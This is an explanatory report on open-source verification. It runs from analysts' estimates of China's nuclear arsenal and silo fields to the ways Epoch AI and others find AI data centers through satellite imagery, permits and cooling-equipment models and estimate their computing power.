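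Checking China's plutonium supply would have exposed the mistake even if the sources had looked sound. In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen (2011) calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium. China had about 1.8 tons, enough for 450 to 600 warheads. In Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis assumed more plutonium per warhead. He put the likely maximum at 375 and the extreme upper bound at 700, counting every plutonium weapon China had ever made.

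Karber's team also drew bad inferences from good evidence. It counted all of China's ballistic missiles as nuclear, though most were conventional or could carry either kind of warhead. It identified a valley near Kunming as a base for DF-31 missiles, but when Kristensen laid a picture of the missile's launcher over the satellite image, the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for it. He thought the place looked more like a munitions depot. The length of a tunnel is also weak evidence of how many warheads are in it. Karber had asked why a country with 300 warheads would dig so much. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2011) answered that the United States had itself feared, in the late 1970s, that its missiles were vulnerable to a Soviet attack. A country with few missiles has even more reason to protect them.

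In August 2012 the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, rejected high estimates of China's nuclear arsenal. He told reporters that China had "several hundred" warheads, as Kristensen reported in *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*. A law signed the following January nevertheless ordered the command to report on whether the United States could destroy the tunnels with conventional or nuclear weapons, according to a *Defense News* article reposted by the China Speakers Bureau.

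### Missile silos in the desert

Ten years after the tunnel study, analysts looking at China did much better. On June 30, 2021, the *Washington Post* reported that researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California had found 119 nearly identical construction sites near the city of Yumen. The Anchorage Daily News carried the story as *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). The researchers had used commercial satellite images, in which large shelters mostly hid the silo holes.

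The analysts identified the silos by comparing the shelters at Yumen with those at Jilantai, a known missile training area where earlier pictures had shown silo parts lying outside shelters of the same kind. A few pictures of Yumen also showed a round excavation before a shelter covered it. The sites were about three kilometers apart across some 700 square miles, a spacing that would make little sense for most other buildings. In their 2021 account on the blog Arms Control Wonk, the analysts also corrected a mistake. They had first thought that all the work began after February 2021, but older images showed that some had started in March 2020.

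Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists searched the deserts of Xinjiang for the same pattern and found a second field near Hami, with an estimated 110 silos. In August the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reported a third field, in Inner Mongolia. Lee's *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* used free images from the European Space Agency, so anyone could have repeated the find, even though a government institute made it.

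The US government probably knew already. According to a *New York Times* article preserved on News Sniffer as *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China*, American spy satellites had likely spotted the construction months earlier, though the White House declined to comment. The outside analysts made it possible for people outside the government to discuss it. That November, the Pentagon's annual report on China's military described the three fields.

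Outside analysts could not see what the silos would hold. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* noted later in 2021 that China had neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were missile silos. A state may also dig more silos than it has missiles to make an attacker waste warheads on empty ones. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos, which photographs of closed silos could not have shown.

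### A disputed explosion at Lop Nur

In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang. The public evidence was a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles away. A State Department official said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

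Outsiders could check this against another set of instruments, the test ban treaty's sensor network, which the CTBTO runs from Vienna. In February 2026, the CTBTO said its stations had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test. The network can identify tests of about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the CTBTO could not tell what had caused them. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, points out that the events' coordinates lie well over 100 kilometers from the test site. That fits poorly with the American account, though analysts cannot locate such faint events precisely.

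Satellite images didn't settle the matter either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez examined the site for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They saw no significant change around the northern test tunnels in pictures from March 26 and June 25, 2020, according to a summary in Iran Daily. They were right to conclude only that the images neither supported nor disproved the charge, because a test might have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in one of those tunnels without leaving a visible mark.

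The US government has since tried to improve its own instruments. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a "decoupled" test, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock. Better sensors will help only if analysts can get the data. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* reports that in 2020 the State Department accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to sensors on Chinese territory, much as the Soviets had switched off NRDC's sensors.

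### Contents, intentions and inspectors

Independent analysts have been good at finding and counting large, stationary objects, but much worse at determining what is inside them and what governments plan to do with them. Kristensen was right about China's arsenal in 2011, but he also wrote that no vast expansion was in sight. In 2021 he and Korda called the silo fields "the most significant expansion of the Chinese nuclear arsenal ever." Governments with better sensors make such mistakes too. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have 818 warheads by 1994, which Kristensen notes never happened. In 2003 the United States went to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

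The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors inside nuclear sites to check what they contain. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the inspectors measure it, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The agency's analysts also use commercial satellite images to compare a site's buildings with the state's declarations, prepare for visits, and look for undeclared construction. The agency relies more on these images where inspectors have no access. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009, and the agency has since monitored the country's Yongbyon complex mainly by satellite. It can report new buildings or signs of cooling at a reactor, but it says it cannot confirm what the plants are doing without access.

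Images are also of limited use until someone knows where to look. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies, as well as its own more limited information, to find undeclared sites. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz to the public in 2002. An older version of the verification system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite it. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system for each type of nuclear treaty, though a violation that nobody has discovered would not be in the record.

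### How AI differs

The methods used to find the silos also suit AI data centers, which are likewise large and fixed in place. Epoch AI recognized Amazon's Mississippi site by its design, much as Korda recognized the silo field at Hami by its resemblance to the one at Yumen. Few companies make AI chips, just as few plants make plutonium, so analysts can similarly reject estimates of the total number of chips that exceed what could have been produced.

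But a country's chip supply limits its AI less strictly than its plutonium supply limits its warheads. A warhead needs several kilograms of plutonium, and designers can reduce that only so far. AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so capping a country's chips does not permanently cap what its models can do. Baker therefore says that any treaty threshold based on compute would need updating.

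Dual use complicates monitoring of both nuclear technology and AI, because the same materials and equipment serve permitted and forbidden purposes. Uranium, for example, fuels power stations as well as bombs. A nuclear inspector can take a sample and measure how enriched the uranium is, but there is no comparable test for a chip. AI development also produces nothing like the shock wave from a nuclear test, which instruments in another country can record without the tester's consent.

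AI is even harder to track because models can be copied. If a state moves ten warheads from a base to a hidden bunker, an inventory of the base may reveal that they are gone. Copying a trained model onto a disk leaves the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing. The copy still needs chips to run on, though usually far fewer than its training required.

Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with preparation, states could reduce the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to ones they have managed before. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But he is optimistic about mechanisms built into AI chips, which inspectors would have to examine in person and an outside analyst could not check from a satellite photograph.

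## Finding AI data centers in satellite images and public records

From above, most AI data centers look much like other large industrial buildings, so analysts usually start with a lead that narrows the search to a county or an industrial park before turning to satellite images. Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. Some sites turn up by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch's researchers also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

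### From a lead to an address

If a lead names only a town or county, the researchers search the area by eye, using Google Earth and the European Space Agency's free Sentinel-2 images. The Sentinel-2 images are frequent and recent, but each pixel covers ten meters of ground, so they can show a cleared field or a new roof but not a generator. Once the researchers find a candidate, they buy a high-resolution image of it or pay a satellite company to take a new one. A single recent image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so it makes sense to search with free ones first.

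When a search turns up nothing, Epoch's researchers use AI tools to look for documents that mention the project, and they often find a more precise address in a permit file.

The Federation doubts that analysts could find data centers from images alone, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize without some idea of where they are. Software might eventually do the searching, but someone would have to train it on many images, and it would still have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. For now, analysts rely on someone having talked about a site or filed a form, so they could miss a data center that its developer is trying to hide.

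### Telling a data center from a warehouse

The main hall of a large data center is usually the biggest building in the area and has a flat, pale roof, but the same is true of many warehouses. A building with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse. To identify a data center, Epoch looks for a combination of cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The table combines Epoch's guidance with the Federation's and lists the two common kinds of cooling equipment separately.

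| Feature | Appearance from above | Pixel size needed | What an analyst may confuse it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Large blocks with a row or cluster of big round fan openings | 50 cm or smaller | Air-cooled condensers |
| Air-cooled chillers | Container-like boxes in neat rows, with many small fans on top | Under 30 cm to make out the fans | Backup generators, if the fans are too blurred to see |
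| Backup generators | Long, pale boxes without fans, lined up beside the hall, sometimes with exhaust stacks | 50 cm or smaller | Chillers, or the larger gas turbines that supply a site's main power |
| Substation | A gray slab with steel frames, transformers and cables | 50 cm or smaller | A switchyard, which has no transformers, or a substation that serves a neighbor |

Any of these features may be missing. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Chillers that use water are generally indoors. Substations in China are often inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables showing. The same can be true in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Most of the Federation's guidelines are based on American sites, so an analyst who applies them elsewhere should expect more mistakes.

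Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number and type of chips are hard to work out from them. The Federation agrees that satellite images can't show chips under a roof, but points out that pictures taken before the roof goes on can show the floor layout, from which an analyst might estimate how many rows of equipment the building will hold.

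The best time to watch a data center is during construction. The developer clears the site, lays foundations, puts up steel, adds a roof and walls, and then installs cooling and power equipment, and each step changes how the site looks in images. A finished data center hardly changes. Cars in the parking lot show only that people are at work. Epoch sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to find out whether a site is operating.

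### What permits and tax agreements add

American developers normally need air-quality, water and building permits, and many local governments put the documents online. The air permit is especially useful because it lists the site's backup generators, which pollute the air when they run, and how much power each can produce. Companies often install enough generators to carry the whole site at its peak, so their total capacity is a fair estimate of the site's peak power. Epoch warns that this is less and less true of the largest AI data centers, some of which have far less backup, so an estimate based only on generators would be too low for those sites.

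Gas turbines need an air permit too, and the applications often include blueprints, the number of buildings planned, the address and the owner's name. A permit document for a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, lists the cooling system's capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Tax records can also help. Epoch researched a data center called Goodnight using a tax abatement agreement, a contract in which a government lowers a developer's taxes.

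Permits and satellite images fill each other's gaps. A permit often shows how many buildings a developer plans to put on a site that is still a bare field in the images. But developers can change their plans after getting a permit. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, which anyone reading only the permits would have missed. Neither source reliably identifies who uses the chips, because AI developers rent much of their compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon and often keep secret which building it is in.

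### An early announcement at Ajman

The Federation's study tested what images can add to a company's own account. Its author had worked on Epoch's database, so the study is not an independent check on Epoch's methods. The first case was a data center in Ajman, UAE. Khazna, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, announced it in October 2024 as a 100-megawatt site with 20 data halls and said it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025.

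Satellite images support Khazna's first claim, made on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the beginning of a road.

Khazna's next claim matches the satellite images less well. On April 21, 2025, the company said that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern side. That image was taken 18 days before the claim, so it can't disprove it alone, but later images are stronger evidence against it. In late May and June the builders still seemed to be laying concrete, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion on August 22.

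The Federation says that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", or may have timed the announcement to make the project look further along than it was. The images don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a reader who took the announcement at face value would have overestimated the construction's progress by about four months.

In the same April statement, Khazna also delayed the opening, moving the end of the "initial project phase" to December 2026. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so the original 15-month schedule was a warning sign even without satellite images.

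### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

The second case was Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI announced in June 2024. The Federation mainly wanted to show that an analyst could identify the equipment there. It found three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of one as 150 megawatts, and another looked about the same size, so the study inferred that it could also supply about 150. This matched plans the utility had announced five months before the date of the image, so the match is a consistency check rather than a successful prediction.

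Memphis residents cared more about the gas turbines that xAI brought in to power the site, and they were the first to notice them. In August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group, asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits it had issued for the site. The department found none, according to the center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The center represents opponents of the project, but its chronology is the most detailed public one.

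In April 2025 the center commissioned a flight over the site, and the photographs showed 35 turbines. None of them had a permit at the time. By the center's account, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the county did not grant it until July 2, a date that Belanger (2025) confirms in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. Two other sources seem to be mistaken about the permits. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* reported that 35 was more than double the 15 turbines the company had permission to run, and the Federation wrote that xAI had been offered permits for 15 in 2024.

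The mayor of Memphis responded that only 15 of the 35 were running. A turbine looks the same in an ordinary photograph whether it is on or off, so the center sent up a second flight with a thermal camera and found more than 30 turbines operating. Satellites may eventually make such flights unnecessary. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that can take thermal pictures in which each pixel covers as little as 3.5 meters across.

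County officials said temporary turbines needed no permit, and the Tri-State Defender reported that more than 30 had run under a claimed 364-day exemption. In June 2025 the NAACP gave notice that it would sue. The center says xAI then removed all the turbines that lacked a permit, but Belanger reported that images still showed 24 on the site around the time the county approved 15. The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed the permit. The county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal 6–1 in December, according to the Memphis Flyer.

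A month later the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its rules on turbines and stated that even portable or temporary ones require permits. The NAACP argued in a statement that the exemption had never existed.

The Federation counted only 12 turbines in an image from October 19, 2025, which supported its conclusion that xAI was keeping within its permit. It also concluded that the images proved the company had changed its behavior, but this went too far because xAI was by then installing turbines somewhere else.

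### Across the state line

In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the border from xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. By November, Epoch had noted turbines there and neighbors had begun to complain about the noise. Mississippi's regulator had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit, as Gaffney explains in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. (SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI.) Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* used thermal drone footage to report that the plant was flouting clean air rules.

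The known number of turbines in Southaven kept rising. The NAACP's lawsuit, filed in April 2026, alleges that xAI installed 27 between August and December 2025. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) put the total at 59 in July, citing messages between regulators and the company. By the end of that month regulators had counted 69, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. Together they could produce about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to the state's largest power plants. The highest count came from the regulators' own records, whereas in Memphis a photograph had exposed a gap in the official record.

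The legal dispute now has two parts, one about the temporary turbines and the other about a permanent plant. Mississippi approved the 41-turbine plant in March 2026. Opponents appealed, and in November the regulator upheld its decision after two days of testimony, according to The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*.

The NAACP's suit concerns the temporary turbines. In June the US Justice Department intervened on the company's side. The Defense Department has called the data center critical to national security (DiGangi 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). In July the company agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company says removal will take a year, so some of the turbines may still be there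 next summer (Campbell 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*).

The court has let the suit go ahead. On October 19 it rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case, finding that the Clean Air Act gives the government no right to dismiss a citizen's suit on its own authority, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown also denied the company's motion to dismiss. She rejected its argument that the turbines are "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules and ruled that the NAACP has the right to sue, a point Ireland (2026) also reports in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. The ruling did not address whether the company had broken the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses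 Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which draws on reporting by CNBC and TechCrunch.

The photographs mattered largely because residents could sue on their own. The county had seen the aerial evidence and still held that no permit was necessary. People who find a discrepancy at a data center abroad usually can't take it to court.

### Other data center maps

Several organizations publish or sell maps of data centers. Parts of SemiAnalysis's paid model may well be better than Epoch's database, but people who have not paid for it cannot check this or trace its figures back to photographs.

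The US Department of Energy funds a free alternative whose data anyone can download. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Mapping the Future of Data Centers* (2026) describes an atlas that combines public data on where US data centers are with maps of fiber-optic cable, electricity and water. The atlas also projects where companies are likely to build the next very large data centers. It includes ordinary data centers as well as those for AI, and it suits a water utility planning for the next decade. Epoch's database is more useful for finding out how much AI compute a particular company has.

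Residents can also do some of this work. In February 2026, the Center for Progressive Reform and an environmental justice group in North Carolina held a webinar, *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking*, that offered training in free tools for obtaining and processing satellite images.

### How much of the world's compute Epoch has found

Epoch's coverage is the best available measure of how much AI compute these methods can find. When Epoch launched the database in November 2025, it estimated that the sites it listed held 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, 404 Media reported. By December 2026 the estimate had risen to 46 percent. The share tripled while companies were quickly installing new chips, so the compute in the database grew at a faster rate than the worldwide total.

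The interval around the latest figure is wide, from 30 to 79 percent, because Epoch has to estimate both the compute at the sites in its database and the world total, which it derives from its figures on chip sales. This range implies that between 21 and 70 percent of the world's AI compute is outside the database.

More effort would find many of the data centers that Epoch has not included. With some exceptions, Epoch leaves out those that opened before 2024, and it mostly works through the rest in order of size. Data centers under 100 megawatts will be harder to find because they attract less news, and some occupy existing buildings in cities, with none of the equipment that stands out at a large campus. Epoch thinks that together these small sites could hold a significant amount of compute.

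Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites in late November 2026, most of them in the United States, with 14 in Texas alone. This is partly because the United States has the most large AI data centers, but also because American sites are easier to research. Local governments elsewhere may not publish permits, and without them analysts have little idea what a developer will build next. Epoch tries to compensate by including smaller sites abroad than it would in the United States.

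Comparing countries by adding up the sites on the map will therefore exaggerate the American lead by an unknown amount. The error is probably largest for China, where secrecy laws restrict the records the method depends on.

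## Estimating a data center's computing power from the outside

A photograph of a finished data center usually shows the equipment that cools the chips, though not the chips themselves. From this equipment, an analyst can estimate how much electricity the site can use, then how many chips that electricity could run, and then how much compute those chips provide. Epoch AI publishes its formulas for each step, so anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate.

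### From cooling equipment to power

The calculation starts with IT power, the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads.

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Capacity per cooling unit is the rate at which one unit can remove heat. Epoch's researchers estimate it from features visible from above, such as the type of unit, the number of fans, their diameter and the area the unit covers. They used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how these features relate to capacity, with separate formulas for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. The cooling overhead is a number greater than one that accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove.

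Multiplying IT power by the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE, gives the total power the facility can draw. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence of a different value. Reports may give either IT power or total power, so the same data center may be listed at 100 megawatts in one and 140 megawatts in another.

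The permit for Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the cooling formula because it lists the water flow, 144,480 gallons a minute. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model gives about 30 megawatts per tower, or 210.5 megawatts in total. By industry convention, three gallons of water a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the flow in the permit implies about 211.7 megawatts. The two figures differ by less than 1 percent.

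However, this confirms only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's database page *Google Omaha* gives each building 79 megawatts of IT power, little more than a third of the modeled cooling capacity. Lights and power supplies could not produce enough heat to explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for the hottest days of the year. If 79 megawatts is right, an analyst who assumed that cooling capacity only slightly exceeds IT power would have estimated more than twice the building's true IT power.

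### From power to chips

The next formula turns power into a number of chips.

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power that one AI chip draws by itself, which manufacturers usually publish. The server holding the chip also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. Server overhead is the ratio of the whole server's power to that of its AI chips, and IT overhead is the ratio of the site's total IT power to that of its AI servers. Epoch sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip. It calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets, and for other makers' chips it uses a single figure of 1.74 that combines both overheads.

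Two more formulas convert the chips into compute.

Performance = chip quantity × operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the number of 8-bit operations that one Nvidia H100 can perform per second at its theoretical peak. These are calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits each, the format Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. The figure on Nvidia's data sheet is twice as high because it includes the speedup from sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Most frontier training doesn't use this shortcut, so Epoch halves the figure.

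Estimates can easily be off by a factor of two. Someone might halve the data sheet figure for one chip but forget to halve it for another. Product names can also cause confusion. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, so a company that reports having 50,000 GB200 chips could mean 50,000 or 100,000 B200s. Epoch finds that industry sources usually mean the lower number, but it checks each case against other evidence.

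Suppose a data center has 50 cooling units that can each remove 2.4 megawatts of heat, and its cooling overhead is 1.2. Its IT power is then 50 × 2.4 ÷ 1.2, or 100 megawatts. If each chip draws 1,000 watts and the combined overhead is 1.74, each chip accounts for 1,740 watts, so the site holds about 57,000 chips. If each chip can perform 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the site has about 116,000 H100-equivalents.

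If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site could hold roughly 41,000 to 80,000 chips, and its compute could be 83,000 to 163,000 H100-equivalents. Both ranges assume that the analyst has identified the chip correctly.

### Working out which chips are inside

Sometimes a company announces what it has installed. 404 Media quotes a database entry that lists 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips at one site, based partly on Elon Musk's tweets. When Epoch knows the number and type of chips, it can calculate IT power from them instead of using the cooling formula, and it considers the chip-based estimate more trustworthy.

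Usually nobody has announced which chips a data center uses, so Epoch looks at which chips the owner was acquiring shortly before the site opened. It assumes that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. For a Google data center that started operating in early 2026, this method suggests a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, the TPU v6e and v7. For a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it suggests Nvidia's B200.

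The inference can be no more reliable than the ownership data. Epoch AI's dataset covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but is weaker for the years before 2023. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. An analyst studying a site that belongs to one of the remaining owners would have much less evidence. The reasoning could also be circular, since Epoch's figures for xAI's chips come from its study of xAI's data centers. Epoch says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it infers what a site contains.

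An estimate of computing power depends heavily on identifying the chip correctly. In Omaha, for example, Epoch gives the first three buildings 79 megawatts of IT power each but very different amounts of compute.

| Building | Started operating | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |

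Epoch estimates that the third building has nearly three times the compute of the first because it assumes the third contains newer chips. It expects a fifth building to open in 2028 and projects that this building will provide about 400,000 H100-equivalents from the same 79 megawatts. A researcher who misjudges the chip generation could therefore make a much larger error than one who overlooks a cooling tower. Owners can also replace the chips in a finished building with newer ones, which might not change its appearance.

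### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI has checked its cooling model in cases where it had better information. In two cases it learned the actual cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exactly right. In others it had a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be as high as double or as low as half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, though Epoch has not seen errors that large.

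These results are good for estimates made from outside the building, but they probably overstate the method's accuracy. Epoch acknowledges that its largest error was bigger before it tuned the model using some of the reference data, and a model tuned to fit certain sites will fit them fairly well. A better test would be to publish estimates for new sites, then compare them with permits or company reports when those come out.

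In another comparison, the Federation of American Scientists considers Epoch's estimates for the Colossus site in Memphis, which ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, consistent with the published figure of 300. However, a range that wide would be consistent with almost any plausible figure.

The evidence is stronger for Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch has six sources for its power, some of them direct reports and others based on the cooling and chip models. The chillers are easy to recognize in a sharp image because each has 24 fans. The six sources put total facility power at between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch judged 147 the most trustworthy figure. The sources may not all be independent, though. The developer, Crusoe, published information on both the site's power and its number of chips in the same report, so estimates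 that start from that report would share any mistake in it.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Cooling towers evaporate water, which removes much more heat than blowing air over pipes, so using the wrong formula gave an absurdly high answer. The researchers might not have noticed the mistake if the answer had been only twice the correct one.

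The cooling formula doesn't work on Amazon's usual design, which has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* covers an Indiana site, one of the largest in the world, with more than a gigawatt of IT power. Epoch based that estimate on satellite images, regulatory filings, chip efficiency and other people's reporting.

When Epoch's estimates for many sites are added up to get a total for a country or a company, random errors partly cancel out, but errors from a shared assumption don't. For instance, the combined overhead of 1.74 comes from the specifications of one Nvidia server, but Epoch also applies it to chips made by Google, Amazon and others. If those companies' servers use less power for each chip than Nvidia's, Epoch will have undercounted the chips at all of their sites.

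### Huawei's data center at Horinger

The method is most valuable where companies and governments disclose little. Epoch estimates, for example, that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. Epoch relied on seven high-resolution images, company disclosures and estimates of which chips Huawei had available. Construction began in October 2023 in three zones, and the researchers followed each building from land clearing to operation.

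Epoch's researchers looked for moving fans to decide when a building had started running. A satellite camera typically records different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan blade appears in a different place in each color and leaves colored smears in the image. In June 2025 they saw such smears on some of the cooling towers at Building 1, which was also structurally complete, and counted the building as operational.

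An image from March 5, 2026 showed condensed water vapor above some of Building 1's towers, which suggested that they were still working. Building 4 also had towers by then, but there was no vapor above them, and a crane still stood over the building. Both buildings were in the same weather, so a warm or dry day could not explain the difference. By May 12, some of Building 4's fans were moving and cars were parked outside, and Epoch added the building's 45 megawatts to the total. Building 5 followed in August.

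The two pictures were taken nearly ten weeks apart, and Building 4 could have started at any time between them. Moving fans show that the cooling is on, but not that the halls are full of chips. Epoch tries to allow for empty racks by multiplying the buildings' capacity by about 76 percent, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding district. The rate at Huawei's own site could well be higher or lower. The database's $6.4 billion cost figure for the site can't be used to check any of this, because Epoch calculates it by multiplying IT power by a standard cost per watt.

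According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Ben Cottier of Epoch calculated in November 2026 that Horinger had 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch's database listed Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents that month. Using the more recent estimate of 1.5 million, Horinger has between 5 and 6 percent of Colossus 2's compute. Horinger would have been a record holder two years earlier. The largest data center Epoch had identified in early August 2024, a Google site called Papillion, had 80,000 H100-equivalents. Since then, the record has doubled about every seven months.

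The gap in electrical power is much smaller. In November Horinger had 18 percent of the IT power of Colossus 2, so the American site was getting about two and a half times as much compute from each megawatt. This difference depends on Epoch's judgment that Horinger uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. If Horinger used chips like those at Colossus 2, perhaps smuggled into China, the same 170 megawatts could support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the site might look identical from above.

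### Heim and Pilz's objection

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz questioned the value of satellite images in late 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their doubts covered a site's power use as well as the number and type of its chips. They were not skeptical about tracking compute in general. Both had contributed earlier that year to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which makes the case for regulating AI through compute.

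Epoch's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to distinguish Horinger from Colossus 2, but not to show that a site with a limit of 100 megawatts has exceeded it by 20 percent. Heim and Pilz were right that images don't reveal the type of chip. The number of chips depends on the type, so both have to come from ownership data or company statements.

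In its reply, the Federation defends satellite images as a way to verify construction and broadly estimate capacity, but does not recommend them for measuring compute. It also points out that an ordinary image cannot show how fast a fan is turning, so the results are estimates of what a site could use rather than what it is using. Epoch says that data centers typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity.

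Scher and Thiergart also think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Cooling capacity can partly help to tell them apart. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, AI sites use an exceptional amount of power in a small space, so they need a lot of cooling. At Horinger, the west and south zones later acquired the cooling capacity that Epoch associates with AI, but the north zone did not, so Epoch left it out of the total.

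Heat alone doesn't show that a facility is training AI models, because Bitcoin mines also give off heat. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where the largest such mine uses 700 megawatts.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

Even a perfect estimate of a site's computing power would not show who is using it, because AI developers rent so much of theirs. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. Its data now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which Musk's company built and still owns.

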